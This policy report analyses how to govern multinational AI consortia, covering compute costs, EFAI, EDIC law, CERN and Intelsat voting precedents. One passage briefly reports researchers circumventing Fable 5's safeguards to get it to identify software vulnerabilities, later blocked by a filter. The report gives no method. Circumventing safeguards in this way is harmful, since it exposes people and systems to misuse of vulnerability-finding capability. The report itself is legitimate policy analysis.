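# Governing Multinational AI Development Consortia: Shared Computing Power and Partners' Independent Work

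## What a multinational AI consortium is and why states want one

A multinational AI consortium is a body through which several states, often with companies, jointly develop artificial intelligence under agreed rules. The partners pool money, machines, staff and data and share what they produce, usually a large general-purpose model. Seven European states launched one such venture, the European Future AI Initiative, in December 2026. A year earlier, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) had proposed a partnership of mid-sized economies in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, to build models at or near the level of the best American ones.

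Each partner in a consortium wants an advanced model that it could not pay for alone. Each also wants to keep what it has at home, perhaps a national AI company or a supercomputer it has already bought. A partner's independent work is any AI, computing or chip development it does outside the joint programme, and a carve-out is a clause that protects this work. A wide carve-out may leave the joint programme short of chips and people, but the states with the most to contribute may refuse to sign if it is too narrow.

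### What a model requires

A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, thousands of specialised chips process text and other data and adjust the weights to improve the model's output. Running the finished model to answer users, called inference, also requires chips. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. A customer who uses the model over the internet has no copy and loses access if the developer switches off the service.

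Frontier models, the most capable models of their time, need industrial-scale computing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest AI supercomputer known in March 2025, Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 AI chips, its hardware cost about $7 billion, and it drew 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households. By comparison, Germany's public supercomputer Jupiter has 24,000 AI chips. The hardware cost and power needs of the leading machines have doubled roughly every year, and companies' share of the computing power in the paper's dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Governments that pool only their own machines would therefore have relatively little computing power to share.

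A consortium also needs staff and data. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as having ties to countries other than the United States and China. These are people a consortium might try to recruit, but they include researchers born elsewhere who now work in America, and hiring them would mean matching American salaries. Most of the text used in training is public, so the main data expense is labelling by experts, which partners could split.

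Agreements about compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models, rely on a few units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. A GPU-hour, the usual unit for sharing a machine, is one AI processor used for one hour. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert a mix of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors with the same total computing power. Colossus had a theoretical peak of 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 10^15 per chip. At that speed per chip, one GPU-hour is about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Ninety days on the whole machine come to 432 million GPU-hours and at most 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, though real training runs reach only part of the peak.

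### Why the cost invites pooling

Training a model costs the same however many people use it, but the cost of running it rises with use. If the training programme costs F and serving each user costs c, a state with n users pays F + cn to build alone and F/k + cn as one of k equal partners. Partnership saves money only on training, which is why proposals centre on joint training and can leave each partner to run the model at home.

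The size of F is disputed. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. Seven equal partners would each pay about $2.9 billion for the cluster. These projections assume that past growth rates will continue, and the Blueprint itself repeats a warning to treat them with caution. They also cover only one run and one cluster, while a developer that wants to stay at the frontier pays for many experiments and failed attempts with every generation.

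In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that the whole project would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. More than half of that, $275–300 billion, would buy about three million Nvidia Blackwell chips and the data centres to hold them. Leicht, an AI policy analyst and self-described sceptic of such projects, warns that he is no expert on chips and that his numbers may be far off. He adds that a consortium would have the advantage of needing less compute for inference than an American company, because it would serve few users in its early years. In *Where is Europe’s AI boom?*, the columnist Soumaya Keynes, who compares the idea of an EU frontier model to her own dream of becoming an Olympic sprinter, mentions a figure of about €800 billion over three years.

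Cost estimates range from billions to hundreds of billions because analysts disagree about how to build advanced models. Abecassis and colleagues think a consortium can save money through clever design and well-chosen research bets. They cite the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which came fairly close to the frontier on smaller budgets. Leicht replies that the low training costs often quoted for Chinese models cover only the final run, and that scale is the only method known to work. Results since then favour his view, at least if the aim is to match the leaders. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Tech race*, Mistral's Large 4, released in October 2026, is the only European model among the world's best 64 and trails its American competitors by about a year. Mistral is a single company, though, so its lag does not settle what a pooled effort could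 achieve.

### Where the computing power is

Abecassis and colleagues put the United States' share of world AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. The American and Chinese figures come from a dataset of about 500 machines that Pilz and colleagues built from company announcements, existing lists and web searches. The dataset covers an estimated 10–20% of all capacity. It includes few of Google's own chips, because Google publishes little about them. It also leaves out any machine with less than 1% of the performance of the leading one at the time, so it understates the capacity of a country with many modest machines. The Chinese numbers are lower bounds, as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes when it uses Epoch AI's data. The sample is also small. The Blueprint's chart for October 2025 shows 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the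 rest of the G7, while Stanford HAI (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, about twelve times the sum of those three.

Newer counts give the same ranking but a lower Chinese share. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research institute Epoch AI now estimates national shares from customs and production records. It also keeps a separate count of who owns the chips.

| What the count measures | Period | United States | China | Source |
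|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where large, publicly known machines stand | March 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Pilz and colleagues |
| Where chips ended up | since 2022, published October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Who owns the chips | end of 2025 | 71%, held by five companies (Epoch AI) | just over 5% (Epoch AI) | as marked |
| Who bought new chips | first half of 2026 | almost four-fifths | a small share | European Council on Foreign Relations |

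China's total is uncertain because the ownership count excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China.

For a consortium, the figures on who owns computing power are more informative than the figures on where it is located. A data centre in France that belongs to an American cloud company counts as French by location, but the American company decides who may rent it. Abecassis and colleagues therefore advise partners to avoid, as far as possible, compute that is located in non-member states or owned by foreign companies. Latecomers are also at a disadvantage. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so if a partner contributes a fixed stock of machines,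 its weight in the venture shrinks quickly.

### The Fable 5 cut-off of June 2026

States would share a programme because of its cost. They could buy access to American models for much less, but much of the case for having a programme is the fear that a supplier, or the supplier's government, might withdraw the service, as happened in June 2026.

On 9 June the American company Anthropic released Fable 5, then the most capable model it had made generally available. A version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent the company a private letter. According to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, the letter required American permission before any foreign national, wherever located, could use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's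 own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the letter the first known American use of export controls (a state's legal power to forbid or license transfers of technology abroad) against a particular frontier model.

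The controls had a domestic cause. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that its later tests reproduced the findings with several weaker models, and that it trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government let a set of US organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days, but foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5. In exchange for the government lifting the controls, Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to new models, and staff and compute for joint research. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved partners.

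Leicht concludes that America's allies are now so weak in AI that Washington can cut them off by accident. The facts support the claim of an accident, since American customers lost Fable 5 on the same day as everyone else. The damage was also limited, because Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. But for a ministry that has built a public service on a foreign model, the motive matters less than the fact that one letter was enough to cut off access. Partners who held the weights of their own model could have kept running it, though they would still need new chips, which come mostly from American companies and are also subject to export control.

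### Influence, safety and the case against

Abecassis and colleagues write that mid-sized states can either adopt foreign AI systems and become dependent, or hold back and become weak as they fall behind. Freely downloadable models ease this dilemma, since nobody can switch off a copy that a state already holds. The Blueprint argues, however, that these models trail closed ones by more than six months overall and by about three months for certain capabilities. It adds that some licences forbid military use, and that governments will press developers to stop releasing weights once the models become dangerous enough.

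States also want influence. A group with a strong model of its own would have more bargaining power over international AI rules than a group of customers, and the Blueprint expects this to hold even if the model never takes the lead. Safety is another motive. The partnership would concentrate on reliable, trustworthy systems, partly for the sake of safety itself and partly to attract paying customers in regulated industries and researchers uneasy about corporate laboratories. It would also add another competitor at the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues hope that competition for scarce researchers would push other developers towards responsible practice. They offer no evidence for this, and safety has the weakest support of the four motives.

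Leicht prefers access agreements that make America depend on its allies in turn. He would resort to a joint project only if the best systems confer a decisive advantage over those a few months behind, the United States proves unreliable, and no cheaper technical route appears. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, and he warns that Washington could offer one partner data centres and exemptions from export controls in return for leaving. He would therefore have partners commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, in a form they could not recover if they left.

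### Arrangements that resemble a consortium

Several other kinds of agreement go by similar names. Pax Silica is a group of states, led by the United States, that cooperates on the supply of materials, chips and infrastructure for AI. Combs (2026), in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, reported on new American initiatives to enlarge it in June 2026. Despite the headline, Pax Silica is not a consortium in the sense used here, because its members cooperate to secure supplies, not to train a model together. Under a purchase deal, a state pays a developer for access and the developer keeps the weights, which is why Fable 5's foreign customers had nothing to run on 12 June. A regulatory treaty commits states to rules about what developers on their territory may do, and it can include rival states that would never share a laboratory.

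In a development consortium, the partners or a body they control hold the weights when the work is finished, which is a practical way to identify one. Mixed forms are possible. For example, Leicht would let outside states buy guaranteed access without full voting rights, which amounts to a purchase deal attached to a consortium.

### The decisions a drafter faces

The drafter's decisions are best taken in order, since each answer narrows the next.

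1. Purpose and legal form. A programme that aims to match the American leaders needs many times the money of one that aims at dependable models for public services, and the legal body must be able to own machines and hire quickly.
2. Membership, contributions and votes. The purpose sets the bill, and the bill decides whose participation is indispensable.
3. The pooling of compute. Partners must choose between one site and several, and settle how many GPU-hours each receives.
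4. Independent programmes. Only when partners know what the joint programme needs can they judge what each may hold back.
5. The wording of the carve-out. Permission in principle has to become limits that an outsider could apply to a particular chip, data centre or training run.
6. Weights and know-how. A partner with its own programme has more use for joint results than a partner without one, so the rules on copies and technical knowledge depend on the carve-out.
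7. Compliance, disputes and exit. Partners should fix these terms before the first large payment, while none of them yet knows who will want to leave.

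## Choosing the purpose and legal form

A consortium's purpose determines what its staff may spend money on and what they may do with a finished model. Its legal form must give it the powers it needs for that work, such as owning or renting chips, employing researchers, holding model weights and going to court.

Governments can obtain these powers in several ways. A treaty organisation exists under international law, and its treaty can oblige members to change their own laws. However, most parliaments have to ratify a treaty first, which can take years. A company is quicker to set up and can hire, buy and borrow like any other firm, but it cannot bind the governments that own its shares. EU member states can also run joint projects through a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal entity that the European Commission creates by decision, without a new treaty.

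Proposals for joint AI development differ mainly in who owns the models, who does the research and what members give up.

### A single exclusive project

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the strictest design. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its signatories would impose a moratorium on everyone else. Its staff would do the research in a highly secure laboratory. The member states would jointly fund it, and all signatories would share the benefits. Companies could still build narrow AI systems, which are designed for particular tasks.

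A single independent project could defeat the purpose of a consortium formed to prevent a dangerous AI system from escaping human control, so signatories would give up all advanced development of their own. Such a consortium needs a treaty, because each state would have to ban this development on its territory and punish violations. It would also need the United States and China as members, since they have most of the world's computing power. A treaty among mid-sized states alone would stop only their own developers. The MAGIC paper sets aside whether governments would accept a moratorium and which rules would enforce it, so drafters can use it to define the consortium's purpose but not to write the treaty's provisions.

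### A government-led partnership with companies

Belfield (2025) proposes that the United States lead a joint project with its allies and companies to carry out the largest AI training runs. In a paper whose long title begins *Domestic frontier AI regulation*, he describes this project as one of four institutions that support one another. States would regulate developers according to the computing power they use, an international agency would check those regulations, and states without certified rules could not import advanced chips. Belfield argues that the joint project would be more legitimate, more secure and harder to misuse than one run by a large technology company or a single state.

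American companies already employ the researchers and operate the data centres, so they would probably do most of the work under government direction. The contracts would then determine who owns the models. A company that contributes its own methods and earlier models will ask for rights in the result, and governments should settle those rights before work starts.

Allies would give up considerable control in exchange for a place in the leading programme. Since the Fable 5 cut-off, they have had reason to demand that a copy of the weights be kept on their own territory. In January 2026 Forethought, a research organisation, outlined a similar American-led coalition called "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite organisation founded in 1964.

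### A joint laboratory beside national programmes

The Blueprint of November 2025 would require less of members, who could continue their national programmes. A joint body would employ the researchers and hold the models on the members' behalf. Members would give up money, chips and some of their best people, all of which their own programmes also need.

"Airbus for AI", a slogan for European or allied cooperation, suggests a looser version. When Aérospatiale of France and Deutsche Airbus of Germany founded Airbus in 1970, they chose a French legal form, the *groupement d'intérêt économique*, or economic interest grouping. The partners kept their own factories and built agreed parts of each aircraft, while the grouping coordinated the work and sold the planes. Partners in an AI consortium could also divide some tasks, with one preparing data, another testing models and a third running a data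 centre. The model is harder to divide, because developers normally adjust all the weights together in one training process. A consortium that copied Airbus would still need one team in charge of that process.

### A common base with separate national models

Project Tapestry is structured as a federation. Its members train a base model together, and each keeps the derivative models it makes from the base. A member makes a derivative by training the base model further on its own data, such as court rulings or medical records in its own language. This takes far less computing power than training the base.

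The members therefore own the base in common, and each derivative belongs to the member whose staff made it. Members give up little beyond their contribution to the base and the freedom to design it as they like. A contract or a small association may be enough to run such a federation, because the joint body does not need to own the derivatives or sell anything.

The federation's weaknesses appear over time. Every member needs a copy of the base weights and can keep using it after leaving, so the threat of losing access will not keep members in the group. When the federation trains a new base, members must repeat their adaptations, because adjustments to one set of weights do not fit another. A member with a successful derivative may also prefer to fund that rather than the next base.

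### What CERN's convention requires

Politicians often invoke CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, when they call for joint AI development. Evertiq's *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI development* (2025) quotes Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, calling a planned set of very large AI data centres "akin to a CERN for AI". These "gigafactories" would serve companies as well as scientists. Like CERN, they would provide expensive shared equipment, but CERN's legal terms are quite different from what most AI proposals need.

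Twelve states signed the CERN convention in July 1953, and it entered into force in September 1954. Its provisions on purpose and programmes are short:

- **Purpose.** CERN provides for collaboration among European states in nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and in closely related research.
- **Publication.** CERN must publish the results of its experimental and theoretical work or make them generally available in some other way.
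- **Military work.** CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements".
- **Optional programmes.** The Council, in which the member states sit, can approve supplementary programmes by a two-thirds majority of all members. A state that has not agreed to take part in a programme has no vote on its activities.

CERN owns the accelerators, but most of the physicists who use them work for universities and institutes in many countries. Members also kept their national laboratories, and Germany founded its own accelerator centre, DESY, in 1959. The arrangement causes little conflict because CERN's product is published knowledge, which one member can use without reducing its value to another.

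Weights are different because anyone who has them can immediately use them for commercial or military purposes. A duty to publish would prevent a consortium from selling exclusive access to its model or keeping a dangerous capability secret. The ban on military work would also be awkward for partners that want to use the model for defence.

The rule on optional programmes is easier to borrow. It lets some members do more inside the common body without forcing the others to join, so members may feel less need to run projects outside it. For example, a group of states could pay for a model specialised in their languages or in weather forecasting. The agreement would have to specify whether these states may use the joint programme's staff and weights for this, and at what price.

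### The European Future AI Initiative

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) most closely resembles the joint laboratory. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) lists its seven founding states as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, acting with the European Commission. They launched it in Paris on 2 December 2026 to combine public computing capacity with private investment.

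Libnanews describes a structure with two bodies. The states are preparing an EDIC, which will pool their computing capacity with capacity made available at European level. A separate laboratory will do the research, hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. It will be a non-profit European company with the EDIC as its shareholder. An advisory committee of scientists and entrepreneurs, sitting in a personal capacity, will help choose the management, the first research topics and the rules for allocating public resources.

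The separation lets governments argue over their contributions in the EDIC while the laboratory hires people on a company's terms. It works only if the governments leave scientific decisions to the laboratory, but a shareholder can usually replace a company's board. A drafter should therefore list the decisions that the EDIC keeps, such as approving the annual budget and the licensing policy, and assign everything else to the laboratory's management.

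#### How much money EFAI has

The French presidency values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners have promised about €800 million of this over five years. The founding industrial partners include AMD, an American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group Schwarz. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* attributes more than €800 million to these two companies, while Libnanews attributes the €800 million to the private partners in general.

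According to both reports, the contribution includes computing time and engineering support as well as money. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* therefore oversimplifies when it refers to initial funding of over €1 billion, since the laboratory cannot pay salaries with donated computing time. The seven states are considering contributing 100 million GPU-hours a year.

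Even if all of it were cash, €1 billion would be roughly a twentieth of the Blueprint's projected cost of the leading computing cluster in 2028. The gap will probably widen. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, a paper by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, estimates that the cost of developing frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year. Over four years, a flat budget would lose about 99% of its value relative to that cost. The Blueprint's projection for training runs implies slower growth, about 2.4-fold a year, but the budget would still lose about 97%.

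#### What EFAI is for

The planned research suits this budget better than competing with the American leaders would. According to Libnanews, EFAI wants to work on new training methods, simulation, tools for scientific research and models of the physical world, which predict, for example, how a scene will change after an action. This research may need large experiments, but it does not require a general model that serves millions of users.

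Press accounts give EFAI several purposes. Telecompaper describes it as a laboratory for frontier models that will reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) describes it as a public-private collaboration to foster new start-ups. These aims call for different rules. A ministry worried about losing access to American models needs a working substitute and the right to run it. Start-ups want exclusive licences, while scientists want to publish. EFAI's purpose clause will have to rank these aims, or its management will face the same dispute over priorities with every project.

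EFAI seems to have grown out of an earlier plan by France, Germany and the Commission, the European Frontier AI Initiative. In January, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that the partners had announced the initiative in November 2025 and meant to launch it in late March. The plans overlap. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists world models and physical AI among the earlier initiative's priorities, and both plans involve a non-profit laboratory. If EFAI is the successor, it launched about eight months late, and in that time the group grew from two states to seven and "Frontier" in the name became "Future".

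#### Why a non-profit

CFG supports the non-profit form because commercial laboratories have little reason to pursue research with distant or uncertain returns. A non-profit would also face less pressure to release new models quickly. Once a result was ready for the market, the initiative would hand it to a new company that private investors could finance.

This is a reasonable case for a research institute, though it comes from an organisation that campaigned for the project. However, a non-profit cannot offer investors a share of future profits, so it depends on its founders for the larger sums that a successful line of research would need. If the laboratory hands its results to new companies, they can raise money from investors, but the laboratory gains funding only if it keeps some shares or royalties.

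CFG also wants the initiative to do security-sensitive research, including work with both civilian and military uses, and warns that the laboratory would be a target for espionage. EFAI's founders promise open science. A laboratory can combine security-sensitive research with open science if the agreement defines which results it will withhold and who decides. If the agreement makes only a general commitment to openness, whoever is in charge when the first dangerous result appears will have to decide whether to withhold it.

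### How an EDIC is created and governed

The legal basis is Decision (EU) 2022/2481, which set up the EU's Digital Decade policy programme. It created the EDIC for "multi-country projects", digital projects that involve at least three member states. The procedure has four main steps.

1. The interested states draft statutes, which cover the body's tasks, seat, membership, voting rights, contributions and intellectual property.
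2. They send the Commission an application with the statutes and a technical description of the project. The state that will host the seat also declares that it recognises the EDIC as an international body for the purposes of value added tax and excise duty.
3. The Commission assesses the application and consults a committee of member states.
4. If the result is favourable, the Commission adopts a decision that creates the EDIC. The body has legal personality from the day the decision takes effect and can then own property, sign contracts and take part in legal proceedings.

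An EDIC has at least two organs, an assembly of members and a director. The assembly takes the main decisions, including those on the budget, and appoints the director, who runs the EDIC and legally represents it. The Commission attends the assembly without a vote, but it can veto activities funded by a centrally managed EU programme. Members are liable for the EDIC's debts only up to their contributions, unless the statutes provide for more. EU law applies first, and the host state's law covers matters that EU law does not.

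The main attraction of an EDIC for an AI consortium is speed, because the founders need no new treaty. Libnanews notes, however, that each EFAI state must still follow its national procedures before joining. There is also some experience with the form, since the Commission created ALT-EDIC, an EDIC for language technologies based in Villers-Cotterêts, France, in February 2024.

The main limitation of an EDIC is that EU member states must keep the majority of votes. Other member states can join an existing EDIC on fair and reasonable terms, and the statutes can let non-EU countries and private organisations take part. CFG would like to bring in Canadian, Swiss and British partners, who could have a role in EFAI but could not control it as equals. The Blueprint's partnership of mid-sized economies would have the same problem. Founders who want non-EU states to hold half the votes need a treaty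 or a jointly owned company.

An EDIC can restrict its members' independent work only if its statutes allow it. The Decision regulates the common body and has no general rule on that work, so any other limit has to come from a separate agreement between the states.

### What EFAI's founders have left open

As of early December 2026, EFAI's two bodies, the EDIC and the company, do not yet exist. The organisers expect operations to begin in the second quarter of 2027 and plan to announce further contributors then. They have about six months to create both bodies, appoint the management and secure the computing time.

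Paperjam's *IA* reports that each state's precise commitment is still to be settled, and Libnanews adds that the launch statement does not identify the sites that will provide the computing time. This matters for the legal form because an EDIC has little to pool if its members have promised nothing definite.

The company's ownership also needs more work. The EDIC will be a shareholder, but the accounts of the launch do not say whether AMD, Schwarz Digits or later partners may also buy shares, or what the founding companies receive in return for their contributions. An American chip designer could reasonably expect the laboratory to use its processors. If the laboratory's software then works well only on those processors, the founders will still depend on a foreign supplier, though a different one.

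Libnanews calls the laboratory a *société européenne*, which may refer to the EU's own company form, the Societas Europaea. The 2001 regulation on that form requires at least two founders with links to different member states to set one up as a subsidiary. If so, the EDIC would need a co-founder, unless it bought an existing Societas Europaea. The company's statutes would also have to rule out dividends, since the form was designed for ordinary businesses.

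The founders have not published licences for results, models or weights. A university will want to know whether it can reuse a model freely, while a start-up may need a period of exclusive use to attract investors. The founders could publish research papers and most models immediately and give start-ups a short exclusive licence for defined products. They should choose the rule before the first valuable result appears, because afterwards each founder will know which rule favours it.

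The launch reports mention no restriction on what the founders may do alone, and several have their own large programmes. SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, is running a €125 million competition to build at least three European frontier laboratories. It planned to fund ten teams from July 2026 and give them computing power and technical support for 24 months. According to Super Express, Poland's digital ministry presents EFAI as part of its wider work and is also developing Polish language models. Hürriyet Daily News reports that at the same Paris summit, Mistral and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML announced plans to develop European computing capacity, and BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML committed to large chip design centres.

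EFAI therefore begins with a very wide, unwritten carve-out. This may cause little trouble while the laboratory does open research at its current scale. If the founders later want a general model that can replace American ones, the laboratory will compete with these programmes for engineers and chips.

### Matching purpose to form

States should also consider whether they need a new body. In June 2026 the European Commission chose EUROPA, a group led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). EUROPA won a competition for a model with more than 400 billion parameters, or weights. Such a competition can produce a single model without shared ownership or votes, but it gives the states less control over what happens afterward.

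The table matches each purpose to the legal form that seems to suit it best. The ownership entries are sensible defaults, which the parties can change by contract.

| Purpose | Suitable form | Who owns the models | Who does the research | What members give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent unsafe development anywhere (MAGIC) | Treaty organisation with power to enforce a ban | The organisation | Its own staff | All other advanced AI development |
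| Keep the most capable models in allied hands (Belfield) | Agreement between governments, with contracts for companies | Governments and companies, as the contracts provide | Mainly company staff under government direction | Much control to the leading state |
| Supply members with a general model of their own (the Blueprint) | Company owned by the states, with a treaty that secures access | The company, with copies for members | A joint laboratory | Money, chips and staff |
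| Pursue open, long-term research (EFAI, CERN) | EDIC with a non-profit laboratory, or a treaty organisation | The laboratory, which publishes most results | Laboratory staff and visiting researchers | Computing time and exclusive use of results |
| Support many national models (Project Tapestry) | Federation based on a contract or an association | All members own the base; each owns its derivatives | A joint team for the base, national teams for the rest | A contribution to the base and freedom over its design |
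| Obtain one open model (EUROPA) | Competition, with no new body | The winner, which releases the model openly | Companies and their partners | Public support for the winner, with little later control |

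## Setting membership, contributions and votes

Once governments have chosen a purpose and a legal form, they must decide who may join, what each member contributes and how much each member's vote counts. These decisions depend on one another. If votes follow contributions, the partners have to assign a value to every contribution, and each new member reduces the existing members' share of the vote.

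### Few founders or open accession

A small group can agree faster and share sensitive technology with less risk of leaks, while a larger one brings in more money and gives more countries a say. Many founders therefore start small and admit others later. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Italy did this with an EDIC for digital commons (software and other digital resources that anyone may use). The Italian government's *Italy, France, Germany and Netherlands launch EU consortium* lists Luxembourg, Slovenia and Poland as observers, a status that lets them watch the body at work before they commit money.

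Founders should set the terms for new members before anyone applies. By the time a state joins, the founders may have paid for years of failed experiments, so the entry fee should include a share of past spending, with interest. The founders also need a rule on whose voting shares shrink when a state joins. If every founder's share falls in proportion, the largest may lose its majority, so it will resist all new members. A cap on new members' combined votes removes that fear but keeps them permanently junior.

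### Cash and contributions in kind

A laboratory can use cash to buy whatever it lacks, but many governments find it easier to offer time on machines they already own. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* notes that EFAI's seven states are considering a five-year contribution of this kind, but that the launch statement does not divide the GPU-hours among them.

If contributions determine votes, the price of a GPU-hour becomes a political question. Suppose one state pays €40 million a year and another provides 20 million GPU-hours a year. They contribute equally if a GPU-hour is valued at €2, but at €1 the state that pays cash contributes two-thirds of the total. Because chips lose value as they age, the partners should have an independent valuer reset the price every year.

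Some contributions have no market price. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests that Taiwan could receive shares at a discount in exchange for providing chip factories. The other members would have to negotiate the size of the discount with Taiwan, and it would depend on how badly they needed the chips.

### Equal and weighted votes

Equal votes are simple and protect small members, but they let states that contribute little decide how to spend larger contributors' money. If EFAI's founders had one vote each and decided by simple majority, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland could outvote Germany, France and Italy on the budget.

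Weighted votes avoid this, but the partners must choose what to weigh. Weighting by computing power would overwhelmingly favour the United States. On the shares that Abecassis and colleagues use, it would hold 75 of 85 points, or 88% of the votes, in a consortium of every country except China. Weighting by financial contributions gives a more even result, and money is easy to count. Votes could also depend on how much each member uses the finished product, but the joint body cannot see this if members run their own copies of a model at home.

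Another method, taken from company law, is to separate votes from profits. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* describes a publicly traded company in which some shares carry one vote and others carry ten. If 10% of the shares carried ten votes each and the rest carried one, the holders of that 10% would have 53% of the votes. Outside investors could then supply most of the money without taking control.

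### How Intelsat's founders reached a deal

Intelsat owned and ran a worldwide system of communications satellites, and its members changed their voting rules completely within a decade. The United States began the effort in 1962, when Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT) to build such a system with other countries. COMSAT was a private company with three presidential appointees on its 15-member board. It later held the American vote in Intelsat and managed the satellites.

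Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the talks took only two years. The American government was behind in the space race and wanted a quick success. It kept the negotiations away from the United Nations, where it expected developing countries to demand one vote per state. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc to strengthen their position, and the American government insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

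The Europeans accepted American control because the agreement was temporary. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which would improve Europe's position in later talks. The Europeans also had little choice, since they lacked the technology for a rival system.

An AI consortium would probably take longer to negotiate. Forethought points out that the United States depends on allies for AI in a way it did not for satellites, above all on the Dutch company ASML for chip-making machines and on Taiwan's TSMC for chips. Allies that can withhold such supplies can insist on better terms.

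### What Intelsat's members paid

Each member paid a percentage of the costs, called its quota, and had the same percentage of the votes. The negotiators derived the quotas from estimates of international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, which raised the American share because these included calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

The members budgeted $200 million for the first phase. If they needed more, no member had to contribute, but other members could pay an unpaid portion and receive the quota that went with it. Total contributions above $300 million required a special conference. The Supreme Court E-Library's *Agreement establishing interim arrangements for the System* (1964) also set 6% annual interest on late payments and suspended the member's rights after three months.

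Voluntary top-ups are riskier for a small partner in AI, where costs rise so fast that further calls for money are almost certain. A state that contributes €100 million to a €1 billion fund starts with 10% of the votes. If the other partners then add €2 billion and the state adds nothing, its share falls to 3.3%.

Intelsat's members also had to decide how to award contracts. The manager had to choose the best equipment at the best price. If bids were comparable, it had to spread the work among members roughly in proportion to their quotas. An AI consortium could copy this rule for data centres and chips, which would give national suppliers a chance of winning orders without forcing the laboratory to buy inferior equipment.

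### Intelsat's voting rules of 1964

Forethought puts the opening American share at 60.1%, but the last two digits are probably swapped. The treaty's annex, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives 61.0%, and its 19 quotas add up to exactly 100%. Newcomers could receive at most 17% of the votes, and all existing quotas shrank in proportion to make room for them. An opening share of 61.0% could therefore fall no lower than 50.6%, close to the floor of 50.5% that Forethought reports, while a share of 60.1% could have fallen to 49.9%, which would have ended the American majority.

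The United States had more than half the votes, so it could carry any ordinary decision as long as members with at least another 8.5 points attended the meeting. Fourteen kinds of important decision passed only if their supporters had at least 12.5 points more than the largest member had alone. These included the type of satellite, the main budget categories, large contracts, launches, user charges and COMSAT's fee as manager.

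To pass a proposal, the United States needed 12.5 of the 39 points held by the other 18 members, so opponents needed more than 26.5 to block it. The Europeans had 30.5 and could block a proposal if they voted together. Support from Britain and France, which had 14.5 points together, was enough for the United States to pass a proposal, while France and Germany's 12.2 fell just short.

For some urgent decisions on satellites, budgets, contracts and launches, the margin dropped to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so with their support the United States could then overrule a united Europe.

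The protection also weakened as Intelsat grew, because the margin was a fixed number of points. At first the United States needed about a third of the other members' votes for an important decision. With newcomers at their 17% ceiling, it would have needed only a quarter, and the original European members would have had about 25 points, too few to block a decision on their own.

Most decisions were unanimous, according to Forethought. The voting rules probably still influenced them, since a member that could be outvoted had good reason to compromise.

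### The renegotiation and the terms of 1973

The interim agreement included a timetable for its own replacement. Intelsat's governing committee had to report on permanent terms by 1 January 1969, the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report, and the new terms were supposed to apply from 1 January 1970. The committee reported on time, in December 1968, but the talks went on until May 1971, and the new agreement came into force on 12 February 1973, more than three years late. The United States lost nothing from the delay because the interim terms stayed in force throughout.

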